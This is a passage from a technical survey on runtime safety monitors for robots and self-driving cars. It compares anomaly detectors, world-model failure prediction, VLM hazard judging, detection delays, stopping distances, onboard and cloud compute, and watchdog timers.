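A density model, an alternative to searching for the closest match, learns how normal embeddings are distributed and flags new ones that fall in sparsely populated regions. A Gaussian mixture represents the distribution as overlapping bell-shaped clusters. A normalizing flow learns a reversible transformation that turns the complicated distribution of real embeddings into a simple bell-shaped one. It calculates how probable a new embedding is from its position after the transformation, correcting for how much the transformation stretches or squeezes the space around it.

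*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods using ordinary street images from the Cityscapes dataset as the normal record. The best combination for detecting real objects left on the road was a normalizing flow on features from Grounding DINO, an object-detection model. With the threshold set to pass 95% of normal images, it missed 16% of the images with road hazards, while averaging the similarity to all stored images, with the same features, missed 47%. With features from one version of CLIP, however, the more elaborate flow did worse, missing 37% compared with 24% for average similarity.

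The same flow flagged 98% of night images and 92% of foggy ones, but only 65% of those taken in rain. This sensitivity to conditions is useful for a general check on a camera system, since on Indian roads a standard image-labelling network trained on Cityscapes did better on the images that the flow rated most normal. It is a nuisance for catching semantic anomalies, because a single score does not show whether the cause is fog or a mattress in the lane. The slow reasoner would have to work that out, and would be called very often on a foggy night.

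For robot arms, motion can be more informative than appearance. In *RC-NF*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a normalizing flow only on successful demonstrations, 50 for each of ten simulated tasks. A segmentation model, SAM2, outlines the objects involved in the task, and the program tracks points on them from frame to frame. The flow then estimates how probable that motion is, given the task and the positions of the arm's joints and gripper. An improbable motion produces a high anomaly score. Processing each frame takes 86.7 milliseconds on an Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, and SAM2 takes more than half of that time.

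The team tested RC-NF on their own benchmark, LIBERO-Anomaly-10, which has three kinds of fault: the gripper stays open when it should close, an object slips out of the gripper, or the arm moves a book towards the wrong compartment of a desk organiser. The main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty frame scores higher than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column gives average precision, which is higher when faulty frames rank at the top with few false alarms among them.

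| Detector | Gripper open | Object slips | Wrong compartment | Average AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NF | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.968 | 0.931 | 0.949 |
| GPT-5 | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.490 | 0.850 | 0.851 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.529 | 0.821 | 0.825 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.517 | 0.819 | 0.831 |
| FailDetect, an earlier flow-based detector | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.770 |

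The three VLMs, all from 2025, were nearly as good as RC-NF at detecting an open gripper but no better than chance at detecting the wrong compartment. They received small images once per second and no demonstrations of the tasks, whereas RC-NF had been trained on such demonstrations. Removing RC-NF's information about the arm's joints and gripper reduced its AUC for the open gripper to 0.633, which makes sense because the object does nothing unusual in that case.

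RC-NF can also trigger a second stage. In trials with a real arm putting a ball into a drawer, a flag first made the arm move back towards its starting position and try again. If that was not enough, for example because someone had closed the drawer, the system called a person or a language-model planner. RC-NF is a good fast detector of task failures, but it is poor at detecting most semantic anomalies because it tracks only the arm and the objects in its task. A fire at the other end of the table, for example, would probably not change its score.

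A monitor can use even less compute by reading the policy's own activations. *Progress Probes P²* (2026) uses them to estimate how far a VLA has progressed through its task, and reports running between 5 and 20,000 times faster than an external foundation-model monitor. Like RC-NF, it learns only from successful runs.

### Tests with newer models

The harbour system that Christensen and colleagues built in 2025 comes closest to repeating AESOP's design. GPT-4o describes each camera image in one sentence, and an OpenAI embedding model compares that sentence with 1,000 stored descriptions of normal scenes. With its threshold set at the 95% quantile, the detector flagged an image whenever the best match had a cosine similarity below 0.7625. It flagged all ten test hazards, which included a burning dock and floating containers, and about 4% of 100 normal images. Ten hazards is a very small sample,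 and all of them were edited into the images. The first stage is also no longer fast, because every check calls GPT-4o over the internet. It can run only once every one or two seconds, which might be enough for a slow vessel but not for a fast drone.

Other recent work has concentrated on the slow reasoner. In *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) had VLMs describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather in separate steps before judging a driving image. This raised recall by about 18.5 percentage points over simpler prompts. The team then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on labels from this process, partly corrected by people, so that it could answer in one step. It caught 90.8% of anomalies in real driving images with 93.8% accuracy, which implies that it flagged about 3% of normal images. The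 test labels were also generated by a model and then reviewed by two people, so the fine-tuned model may have scored higher partly because it had learned the same labelling patterns.

Even a perfect detector of odd scenes would not show whether the robot is behaving safely. Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, point out that a car should drive past a stop sign on a billboard rather than brake for it, though the scene is equally strange either way. Their monitor also has two stages but divides the work differently. Qwen3.8-27B first infers from the early part of a video what the car should do, then compares this with what the car did.

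On 235 generated clips, the monitor caught 77% of the wrong actions, compared with 54% when the same model judged the whole video in one step. False alarms rose from 7% to 12%. In a version of the test with hand-marked decision times, it caught 65 of 70 unnecessary reactions to harmless things but only 19 of 40 cases where the car ignored a real hazard, usually the more dangerous error. It took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on a data-centre GPU, so for now it is too slow to intervene during a drive but could review one afterwards.

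## Predicting a failure before it is visible

A burning landing pad is visible well before the drone reaches it, so a monitor that judges the current image can still warn in time. But a bad grasp may look like a successful one until the gripper closes off-centre and knocks the cup over. Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Foresight to Forethought* that a monitor that flags unusual observations and then reasons about them can react only once the robot has started to fail. That is acceptable if the robot can undo the failure, such as by picking up a dropped screw, but not if it has dropped a glass.

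### Checking a motion before the robot makes it

Many learned policies plan in chunks, short sequences of commands that the robot carries out before planning again. A monitor can therefore examine a motion before it starts. It gives the current view and the planned chunk to a world model, which is trained to predict what the robot would observe after a given action. Another component judges the prediction, and if the outcome looks bad, the monitor blocks the chunk and the robot stops, backs away or switches to another controller.

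The monitor needs both the scene and the plan, because the same motion can be safe in one layout and harmful in another. *WAtcher* replayed two fixed chunks with the objects in different positions, and the robot hit something in 79 of 160 runs.

*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) applies the idea to grasping. The program searches each chunk for the command that closes the gripper. Shortly before that command is due, a world model predicts the scene just after the gripper closes, as a latent state (a compressed internal description) instead of an image. A simple classifier, trained on about 250 labelled grasps per task, estimates the probability of failure from the latent state. If the probability is too high, the robot aborts with its gripper still open.

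In 50 live runs per task, ContactGuard caught 88% of the failing cup grasps and aborted 8% of the good ones. It caught every failing box grasp but aborted 25% of the good ones, and it caught 76% of the failing towel grasps. Prediction helped more with cups than with towels. Scoring the current latent state instead of the predicted one lowered the AUC from 0.960 to 0.829 for cups and from 0.904 to 0.862 for towels.

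### Judging the predicted outcome

One way to judge the outcome in advance is to generate images of the future and show them to a VLM. The VLM needs no training on the robot, and a person can inspect the same images, but either model can make errors. Wu and colleagues tested this approach with a real arm that grasped a cup or a bag of chips. GPT-4o described the outcome correctly 35% of the time from the generated images and 52% of the time from real images of what happened, so better generated images alone would not have been enough.

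Newer VLMs still misjudge real recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on failures and its accuracy on successes, so guessing scores 50%. The best of their 13 detectors reached 77%, and none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depend on contact. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". Blurry generated images would probably make this worse.

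Wu and colleagues got better results by giving the VLM predicted latent states directly. In their system, FOREWARN, the policy proposes 100 plans, which a program reduces to six representative ones. The world model predicts about four seconds of each. An 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, fine-tuned to interpret the latent states, generates a description of each outcome, including details such as which part of the cup the robot grasps. It then picks the plan that best fits the instruction. Its descriptions were correct 82% of the time, close to the 85% it achieved when the latent states were computed from the real outcome.

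Choosing plans this way raised the success rate from 30% to 80% for the cup, from 20% to 70% for the bag and from 10% to 70% for moving a fork into a bowl. Each figure comes from only 20 trials. A plain classifier that read the same latent states did equally well on these instructions. But when the team changed the cup instruction to say that the handle was covered in oil, the classifier never succeeded, while FOREWARN still succeeded 80% of the time. However, predicting, describing and choosing took FOREWARN 3.7 seconds, nearly all of it spent running the VLM. FOREWARN also always picks one of the six plans, so a safety monitor based on it would need an option to reject them all.

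Scoring latent states without images or words is faster. ContactGuard does this for one grasp at a time, and *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) does it for tasks with many stages. *Foresight* builds on V-JEPA 2-AC, a world model whose image encoder learned from internet video. The team kept the encoder and used recordings from each set of robot tasks to train the part that predicts the effects of actions. Before each chunk of actions, the model predicts a latent state of 1,408 numbers. A small transformer then takes all the predictions since the task began and outputs a failure score between 0 and 1. It needs this history because an object on the table is normal before a grasp but suggests a missed grasp after the robot has tried to lift it.

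Foresight's threshold changes as the task proceeds:

threshold at time t = μₜ + q × σₜ

Here μₜ is the average score of successful runs at that point, and σₜ describes how much their scores vary. The team chose q so that a fraction of about α of the successful calibration runs would cross the threshold at some point during the run. If future runs resemble the calibration runs, the false-alarm rate among successful runs should be about α or lower. For simulated household tasks, the team set α at 0.20, which allows false alarms in one out of five successful runs.

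| Simulated tasks | Average length in steps | Foresight's balanced accuracy | Best competing detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, tabletop tasks | 253 | 94% | 88% |
| ManiSkill-Long, longer tabletop tasks | 1,484 | 80% | 77% |
| BEHAVIOR-1K, household tasks | 8,557 | 78% | 64% |

The team chose α separately for each detector and set of tasks to maximise these scores, so the scores are probably somewhat inflated. They also cover whole runs, so an alarm raised after the robot drops a book counts as much as one raised before it. They are better evidence that Foresight recognises failing runs than that it warns early. Each check takes about 184 milliseconds on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre GPU.

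A third design trains a model to output the risk directly from the current view and the planned commands, without separately predicting the future. This is simpler and can work fairly well. In *WAtcher*, a small network of this kind reached a balanced accuracy of 80.2% on chunks the policy proposed. Adding predicted images raised this to 85.3%.

*RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction only during pretraining. The team first trained the monitor on 25 hours of robot recordings to predict features of later images from current images and commands. They then removed the predictor and fine-tuned the monitor to report the current phase of the task, whether the robot has failed and whether it has finished. At runtime, the monitor receives the instruction and recent camera images but not the planned action, so it cannot block a motion before it starts.

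This can be enough when the robot can recover. In 40 trials in which two real arms packed reels into a tote, RoboMonitor detected 15 of 18 failures, and the robot recovered from 13. The robot made no false recovery attempts, although 40 trials cannot rule out a rate of up to about 7%. Each check took 180 to 200 milliseconds. When labels were scarce, the preparation helped more with recognising phases than with detecting failures. With 52 labelled episodes, RoboMonitor's average precision for failures was 46%, compared with 59% for a competing model, Robometer. With 100 episodes, RoboMonitor reached 72% and Robometer 68%.

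### WAtcher's one-second check

*WAtcher*, published in November 2026, generates images of the future but evaluates them with a small specialised network instead of a VLM. Its policy is a world-action model, which generates both future video and robot commands. In simulation, the policy proposes 16 commands at a time, nominally covering 0.96 seconds. The video part of the model then runs again with those commands fixed and produces one low-resolution image per camera, showing the scene expected after the last command.

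The small network, called Safe-Guard, has 1.7 million parameters. It reads the current and predicted images, the robot's state and the commands. It then gives each command a risk score and the whole chunk another, and takes the highest:

risk = max(r₁, r₂, …, r₁₆, r for the whole chunk)

If the risk reaches the threshold, 0.40 in the main version, the robot moves back towards where the previous accepted chunk began and plans again. Three rejections in a row trigger a protective stop.

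To train Safe-Guard, the team altered expert motions, for example by opening the gripper early or lowering the arm into the table. They ran each altered motion and labelled it using recorded events such as collisions and drops. This produced 25,434 examples, 7,392 of them hazardous. Only 126 of these involved danger that depended on what the objects were, such as a knife moving towards a hand. Safe-Guard therefore mainly checks for physical mistakes, and a robot would still need another way to recognise a burning pad.

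The team also built a benchmark of 300 questions from 18 simulated tasks, covering 100 hazardous chunks and 200 safe ones. Each question is whether a chunk would cause a hazard, such as a collision, a fall or a knife touching a hand. In 101 cases, a safe chunk starts from the same scene as a hazardous one, so recognising a dangerous-looking scene is not enough. Ten general models received the current images, the robot's state and the commands, but no predicted images.

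| Model | Hazards caught | Safe chunks flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-Guard | 94% | 5.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71% | 25.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 28.0% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 73% | 33.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 52% | 13.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 65% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 49% | 14.5% | 67.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 48% | 16.0% | 66.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 35% | 7.5% | 63.8% |
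| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 8.5% | 63.3% |
| Cosmos3-Super | 2% | 3.0% | 49.5% |

The Safe-Guard row is for the training run that the team selected on separate data; the average over three runs was 94.2%.

The general models did much better when the commands stated how the gripper would move than when they listed target joint angles for two arms, which are hard to translate into positions. They also seemed to react to objects more than to motion. In questions about a knife, seven of the ten flagged at least 86% of the safe cuts, in which the person's hand was out of the way.

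Much of Safe-Guard's lead comes from training on similar tasks and hazards. When the general models also received the predicted images, a drawing of the gripper's path, the labelling rules and a few examples, GPT-6 Astra's score rose to 81.0%. On four tasks Safe-Guard had not trained on, it scored only slightly higher than GPT-6 Astra, 77.0% to 74.4%. GPT-6 Astra caught 43 of the 57 hazards in those tasks and Safe-Guard caught 36, but GPT-6 Astra also flagged 27% of the safe chunks, compared with 9% for Safe-Guard. Fine-tuning also helps VLMs considerably. An 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL averaged 91.1% on the benchmark after training on the team's data.

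Safe-Guard and the general models differ more clearly in speed. Safe-Guard adds 32 milliseconds per decision, including the time to generate the images. With the fullest inputs, the general models took a median of 21 to 48 seconds per request, which is far too long to judge the next second of motion unless the robot waits.

In a simulated test of 400 trials, hazards occurred in 108 trials without a monitor and 39 with Safe-Guard. They occurred in 62 with a monitor modelled on ContactGuard and set to reject about as many chunks as Safe-Guard. A collision checker with exact knowledge of every object's shape prevented slightly more collisions than Safe-Guard but very few drops, because geometry is not enough to predict whether a grip will hold. Safe-Guard reduced the number of trials in which a hazard began with a drop or similar loss of support from 56 to 25.

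Safe-Guard rejected 666 chunks, 520 of which were safe, so most of its interventions were unnecessary. Each false alarm caused only a short retreat, and the robot completed slightly more tasks with Safe-Guard than without it.

On a real arm, the team staged 60 runs with a bottle in the way, a cup near the table's edge or an approach that was too low. After further training on 258 human-checked examples from the real robot, the monitor reduced hazards from 43 to 6 and raised false alarms in 3 of 60 runs without a hazard. The version trained only in simulation left 25 hazards.

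### When the prediction is wrong

World models are least reliable where their training data is thinnest, which is a serious weakness in a monitor meant for unfamiliar situations. *WAtcher* reports that Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy averaged 92.1% in new scenes from familiar tasks, but 75.9% on the four unfamiliar tasks. The video model's training data already included demonstrations of those four, so a completely new task could be harder still. Safe-Guard is also less reliable on new kinds of hazard. When the team trained it on examples of objects released too early but left out gradual slips, it caught only 44% of the slips.

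A failure detector trained on one policy can make errors on another. Zhang and colleagues trained Foresight on runs by the policy π0.5, and it worked well on another policy, ACT, with an AUC of 0.94. The AUC was only 0.56, barely better than chance, when they trained it on ACT and tested it on π0.5. They suggest that π0.5 sometimes misses an object and comes back for it later, which a detector trained on ACT may mistake for failure.

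A world model may also predict success when the robot is about to fail. Demonstrations mostly show grippers closing on objects and lifting them, so a model trained on them can predict a successful lift after a poor grasp. Wu and colleagues trained their world model on both successful and failed runs so that it would predict both accurately. But adding failures doesn't guarantee better predictions. *WAtcher* trained a separate world model on demonstrations and hazardous examples, and Safe-Guard did slightly worse with that model's images than with images from the policy's own video model, which had learned only from demonstrations. However, if the monitor relies on the policy's video model and that model cannot predict a hazard, the policy may propose a hazardous action and the monitor may accept it.

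Looking further ahead gives the robot more time but makes the prediction less accurate. Small errors build up when each predicted step depends on the previous one, and the policy will probably change its plan after the current chunk. On the real arm, *WAtcher*'s images lost detail beyond about 0.3 seconds. Safe-Guard used images from about 1.07 seconds ahead, which showed at most the rough layout and the arm's position. These images still helped, since a version without them left 13 hazards in the staged runs instead of 6.

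A short window also misses slow consequences. In the 400 simulated trials, 12 of the 39 remaining hazards began after an accepted chunk had ended, for example when a badly placed object tipped over. In a smaller test, a hypothetical detector that rejected every hazardous chunk still left hazards in 3.8% of trials with varied scenes. One second's warning is often enough for an arm that can hold still, but the wheeled robot needs three seconds to brake, however accurate the prediction is.

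More computing can improve the images without extending the window, but the gain is limited. On one set of simulated examples, replacing *WAtcher*'s model with the large video generator it learned from raised Safe-Guard's balanced accuracy from 89.7% to 91.4%, but increased image generation time from 29 to 640 milliseconds. Using the simulator's images of the true outcome raised balanced accuracy only to 93.6%, so some of the remaining errors come from judging the outcome.

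### Using the predictor's uncertainty

To guard against unreliable predictions, a monitor can generate several possible futures for the same plan. If they differ, it can treat the prediction as uncertain and have the robot slow down or ask for help. FOREWARN's world model can produce such alternatives, but Wu and colleagues used only the most likely one. Blocking a plan if any of several futures ended badly would be more cautious. Predicting outcomes for all six plans takes only 0.1 seconds, but the VLM would have more outcomes to describe.

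A simpler signal is how unfamiliar the current scene and plan are, but it works poorly as the only alarm. In *WAtcher*'s tests, an unfamiliarity score caught 39% of hazards while flagging 11% of safe chunks. Zheng and colleagues found that one such score had an AUC of 0.875 for cup grasps but 0.326 for boxes, where failed grasps tended to look more familiar than successful ones. An unfamiliarity score could still be useful alongside a failure score, to warn that the failure score may be unreliable.

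A world model's uncertainty helps only if it is high when the prediction is wrong. A model that has rarely seen a grasp fail might generate ten futures that all show the cup safely lifted, and their agreement would make a wrong prediction look trustworthy. Comparing each prediction with what the cameras later show would reveal the mistake only after the robot had acted, but the robot could then become more cautious before its next motion.

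## Detection delay, onboard computing and lost connections

A monitor's alarm has to come while the robot can still respond, whether the monitor evaluates the current scene or a predicted one. Li and colleagues point out in their survey that the time spent diagnosing a problem can allow the collision the monitor is meant to prevent. Papers often report only the model's response time, which is one part of the detection delay and sometimes a small one.

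### From first sight to a full stop

Detection delay runs from the moment a hazard becomes visible to the moment the fallback starts:

delay = wait for the next image + preprocessing + network + inference + repeated confirmation + actuation

The wait for the next image can last a full sampling interval, because a hazard may appear just after the monitor has taken one. Preprocessing, such as decoding and resizing the image, usually takes milliseconds. Network time is zero if the model runs on the robot. Inference is the model's computing time. If the monitor needs several detections before it raises an alarm, each extra one adds another interval. Actuation is the time from the alarm until the robot starts braking, which can be long if the robot first finishes the commands it has already started.

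A robot moving at speed v that brakes with deceleration a then needs this much room:

stopping distance = v × delay + v² ÷ (2 × a)

Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. Its monitor takes an image once a second, needs 0.5 seconds for inference and raises an alarm after two detections in a row. In the worst case, the hazard appears just after the monitor takes an image. The first image of the hazard then comes a second later, the second image a second after that, and the alarm half a second after the second image. The total delay is 2.5 seconds, ignoring preprocessing, network and actuation delays. The robot covers 3.75 metres in that time and another 0.75 metres while braking, so it needs 4.5 metres to stop.

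The table changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Worst-case delay | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 s | 4.5 m |
| One detection is enough | 1.5 s | 3.0 m |
| An image every 0.5 s | 1.5 s | 3.0 m |
| Inference takes 0.1 s | 2.1 s | 3.9 m |
| Inference takes 2 s, and requests can overlap | 4.0 s | 6.8 m |
| Inference takes 2 s, one request at a time | 6.0 s | 9.8 m |
| The robot first finishes a 0.96-second chunk of commands | 3.5 s | 5.9 m |
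| The brakes are twice as strong | 2.5 s | 4.1 m |
| The robot moves at half the speed | 2.5 s | 2.1 m |

Making the model five times faster saves only 0.6 metres here, while checking twice as often saves 1.5 metres. Removing the requirement for a second detection also saves 1.5 metres and avoids missing hazards that the model detects only once, but it lets more false alarms through. Halving the robot's speed helps most. The two rows for 2-second inference differ because a model that handles one request at a time cannot start on a new image until it has finished the last one, so the sampling interval also grows to 2 seconds.

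Whether these distances are safe depends on how far away the model can recognise the hazard. If the model first recognises a spill at 4 metres, the robot in the original example can drive into it even when every answer is correct.

Monitors that use video can have a much longer delay. NVIDIA's *RT-VLM Performance* describes a service that collects video in ten-second chunks and starts measuring latency once a chunk is complete, when a hazard in the first frame has already been visible for nearly ten seconds. *Progress Probes P²* reports detection time as the share of an episode that has passed at the first alarm. This allows a fair comparison of monitors on the same tasks, but readers need to know how long the episodes last to convert it into metres.

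Some systems sample by distance instead of time. The robot in *A Scene Language Model for Open-Vocabulary Scene Mapping* (2026) sends its model a new image after every half metre of travel. This suits mapping, but a monitor that sampled this way would stop checking whenever the robot stood still, even if someone was walking up to it.

### A driving monitor cut from 25 seconds to half a second

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (March 2026), Runwal, Gajare and colleagues tried to make a 7-billion-parameter VLM fast enough to monitor a car. NVIDIA made the model, Cosmos-Reason1-7B, by further training Qwen2.5-VL on robotics data. It is meant to run beside the driving system once or twice a second and hand control to a fail-safe system when it detects an anomaly. So far the team has tested it only on recorded images and video, using an RTX 5090 desktop graphics card.

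Without optimisation, the model took about 25 seconds per image. The team reduced this to about 0.5 seconds and credits two changes. FlashAttention2 performs one of the model's main calculations with less memory traffic and gives the same result. Quantization stores the model's weights with fewer bits, in this case 4 instead of 16. But in the video test, a version with 16-bit weights also took only 0.485 seconds, so 4-bit weights were not necessary to reach that speed. The attention method and a limit of three tokens per answer probably did most of the work. (A token is a word or part of one.)

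The first accuracy test used 2,162 still images, of which 79% showed road damage. With a long, structured prompt and the 4-bit format NF4, the model caught 47% of the damaged roads and also flagged 38% of the undamaged ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that were correct, was 83%, only slightly above the 79% it would have scored by flagging every image.

Shorter prompts made the results worse and saved no time. A pruned prompt reduced recall to 5.7% with NF4 weights and 12.5% with 8-bit weights. With a minimal prompt, the program could not read any of the answers because the model left out the required XML tags. The video test accepted a bare word such as "Anomaly", so the problem was probably the mismatch between prompt and program rather than short answers themselves.

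For the video test, the team used clips from practice material for the UK driving theory test, with 66 hazardous and 180 normal samples.

| Weights | Time per call | Hazards caught | Normal samples flagged | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (BF16) | 0.485 s | 77.3% | 46.7% | 37.8% | 59.8% |
| 8-bit (INT8) | 0.787 s | 75.8% | 45.0% | 38.2% | 60.6% |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 0.436 s | 10.6% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 68.7% |

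The NF4 version flagged hazardous and normal samples at almost the same rate, so it was close to useless as a detector. It still had the highest accuracy, because most samples were normal and it usually answered "normal". A team that checked only accuracy and speed would have chosen it. The 8-bit version was slower than the 16-bit one because converting the numbers took more time than the simpler arithmetic saved.

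Runwal and colleagues set targets of at least 80% precision, at least 90% recall and an answer within one second. They count the precision target as met, but that result comes from still images and a 4-bit format they say should not be used for video. On video, precision was about 38% at best. No version they tested came close to meeting the precision and recall targets at once, and they advise against using the monitor as the only safety layer.

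The half-second response time also excludes the wait for the next video window. The video test used five-second windows of five frames each and started a new one every two seconds. If a hazard appeared just after one window closed, the next window would close up to two seconds later, making the total delay about 2.5 seconds. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 35 metres in that time. The team suggests requiring several detections in a row to reduce false alarms, but each extra detection would add another 28 metres at this sampling rate.

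### Speed on a robot's own computer

In 2024, Sinha and colleagues timed the parts of AESOP on a Jetson AGX Orin, an NVIDIA computer for robots. The object detector took 0.025 seconds, the small embedding model MPNet 0.028 seconds and the larger Mistral 0.32 seconds. Reasoning through the cloud took 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. The fast detector could therefore run about ten times a second on the drone. The team used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the real flights, since a GPT-4 answer would have arrived long after a landing.

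Jetson AGX Thor, the newer robot computer, can run a VLM of useful size at a practical speed if the answer is short. NVIDIA's *Performance Benchmarks* lists how long several models take to encode an image and process a prompt, and how many tokens per second they then generate. The times below are calculated from those figures, for models with 4-bit weights. Forty tokens is roughly the length of the JSON answers in the warehouse example.

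| Model on Jetson AGX Thor | 3-token verdict | 40-token JSON answer | 300 tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.05 s | 0.25 s | 1.7 s |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.13 s | 0.77 s | 5.3 s |
| Qwen3.5-27B (without image encoding) | 0.41 s | 3.9 s | 29 s |

The length of the answer affects the delay as much as the size of the model does. A 27-billion-parameter model that gives only a verdict is faster than a 7-billion-parameter model that writes a short JSON object. These times are for a single small image, so several frames of video would take longer.

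Speculative decoding can speed up longer answers. A small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, which is faster than generating them one at a time. In NVIDIA's tests, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's speed from 58 to 150 tokens per second. At that speed, its JSON answer would take about 0.34 seconds. Because the large model still checks every token, speculative decoding is less likely to change the verdict than lower-precision weights are.

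Measured times for a complete system are longer than these calculated ones. IntBot's *Real-Time Vision-Language Models on Edge Hardware* (March 2026) describes a reception robot that uses Cosmos-Reason2-2B on Thor to count and describe people. The median time from image to result was 762 milliseconds with 16-bit weights and 510 milliseconds with 8-bit weights. IntBot checked that the two versions wrote answers of similar length but did not report whether they were equally correct. Given the NF4 result, a team should remeasure recall on its own video whenever it changes the precision of the weights.

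Timings from desktop graphics cards need adjusting too. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) calculates that one VLA needs at least 108 milliseconds on an RTX 5090 and 340 milliseconds on Thor, mainly because Thor moves data to and from memory much more slowly. If the same ratio applied to the 16-bit driving monitor, each call would take about 1.5 seconds on Thor and miss the one-second target, though more efficient software might bring it under that target.

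### Onboard or in the cloud

A cloud model can be much larger than any model that runs on the robot, but the robot may wait a long time for its answer. In *LocalNav*, Baumann, Boyle and colleagues (2026) timed 475 requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro from a system that searches buildings for named objects. The median response time was 9.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 5.7 seconds. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about 14 metres in the median time.

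Running the model on the robot does not necessarily shorten the delay. A Jetson AGX Orin takes about ten seconds to generate 400 tokens with the 4-billion-parameter model that Baumann and colleagues used. They trained the model to reason more briefly and then quantized it, and together these changes cut its latency by 80%. It completed 34.5% of simulated searches, compared with 41.6% for the best cloud model. Searching for a stove differs from spotting hazards, so a monitor could lose more or less accuracy than this.

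A closer server reduces delay only slightly if the model writes long answers. Ahmad, Hafeez and Zaidi (2026), in *Vision-Language Models on the Edge for Real-Time Robotic Perception*, connected a Unitree G1 humanoid to the same 11-billion-parameter model on a nearby server and in the cloud. An answer took 1.60 seconds from the nearby server and 1.69 seconds from the cloud. Generating text took more than 85% of the time on the nearby server. A 2-billion-parameter model took less than half as long, but answered 28% of questions about robot manipulation correctly, compared with 41% for the larger model.

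Remote models can also be fast when the task is narrow. The monitor in *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) checks whether a driving model's written reasoning matches its planned path. With one hosted model, it made more than ten checks a second. But the network can add a noticeable delay. In tests of a robot arm, *vla.cpp* (2026) attributes about 161 milliseconds of each round trip to the network.

The delay varies too much for a safety calculation to rely on its average. In *DynaHMRC* (2026), a study of cooperating robots, GPT-4o took roughly 2 to 14 seconds to answer through its API, and a 4-billion-parameter model on a Jetson AGX Orin took roughly 6 to 20 seconds. A designer can limit the onboard delay by capping the number of tokens and reserving processor time, but capping a remote model's tokens does not prevent delays from a congested network or a busy data centre.

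Before flying AESOP, Sinha and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 Turbo 500 test queries. The response times fell into two clusters, with a few much slower outliers. The team allowed 4.3 seconds for an answer, which was enough for about 95% of the queries, and had the drone's planner keep its fallbacks reachable for that long. No answer came late during the flights, but the drone made few queries. If each query had a 5% chance of a late answer, the chance of at least one in 20 queries would be about 64%. The team left the drone's response to a timeout for future work.

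### Sharing the processor and the battery

Benchmarks usually give the monitor the whole processor, but on a robot the policy needs it too. *rMuscle* (2026), a method for speeding up VLAs, ran the policy π0.5 on Thor 13.4 times a second, or about 75 milliseconds per run. If the policy plans five times a second, it uses the processor about 37% of the time. With only the remaining time, the 7-billion-parameter model would need at least 1.2 seconds to produce its JSON answer, instead of 0.77. On the older Orin, *vla.cpp* reports about 470 milliseconds for each chunk of actions from the policy GR00T N1.6, which leaves much less processor time for a monitor.

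Running the policy and the monitor at once may not help much. *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) finds that the policy π0 on Thor spends more time waiting for memory than doing arithmetic. Text generation usually has the same bottleneck, so the two would compete for memory access even when arithmetic units were idle.

A robot that checks eight camera views at once could wait much longer for its first verdict than a single-camera test suggests. When NVIDIA sent eight simultaneous requests to the text model Qwen3-8B, prompt processing time rose from 33 to 426 milliseconds.

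When the policy and the monitor share a processor, the designer has to decide which gets priority. Always favoring the policy slows the monitor when the policy is busiest, perhaps in a cluttered scene where a hazard is more likely. Favoring the monitor may make the robot's motion jerky. Reserving a fixed share of the processor for the monitor, or giving it a separate chip, makes its worst-case delay easier to predict.

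Power limits the choice of computer. Thor's power rating is 130 watts and the RTX 5090's is 575. At full power, Thor alone would use about a quarter of a 500-watt-hour battery in an hour. *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026) first rules out robot hardware that is too slow, then compares the remaining options on cost and on energy measured with a power meter. The same order suits monitors, because an efficient computer is no use if its answers come too late.

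A monitor can slow down during a shift because processors reduce their speed when they get too hot. NVIDIA warns that power settings and cooling affect its Thor results. A team should therefore measure delay on the robot after a long run, with the policy active and in the power mode the robot will use at work, and use the longest delays to calculate stopping distance.

### Watchdogs and old verdicts

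A monitor that crashes or loses its connection raises no alarm, so a simple control program may let the robot continue. A watchdog timer prevents this by starting the fallback if no acceptable answer arrives in time. Runwal and colleagues propose one to enforce their one-second limit. The watchdog should run on the robot, separately from the monitor, so that neither a monitor crash nor a lost connection can disable it.

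Only a valid "continue" should reset the timer. If any message could reset it, the robot would keep moving even if the monitor returned only unreadable text. The timer should also count from when the camera took the image, because a "continue" that took ten seconds to produce describes the scene as it was ten seconds ago.

With these rules, the timeout limits how far the robot can travel on old information:

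maximum distance = v × timeout + v² ÷ (2 × a)

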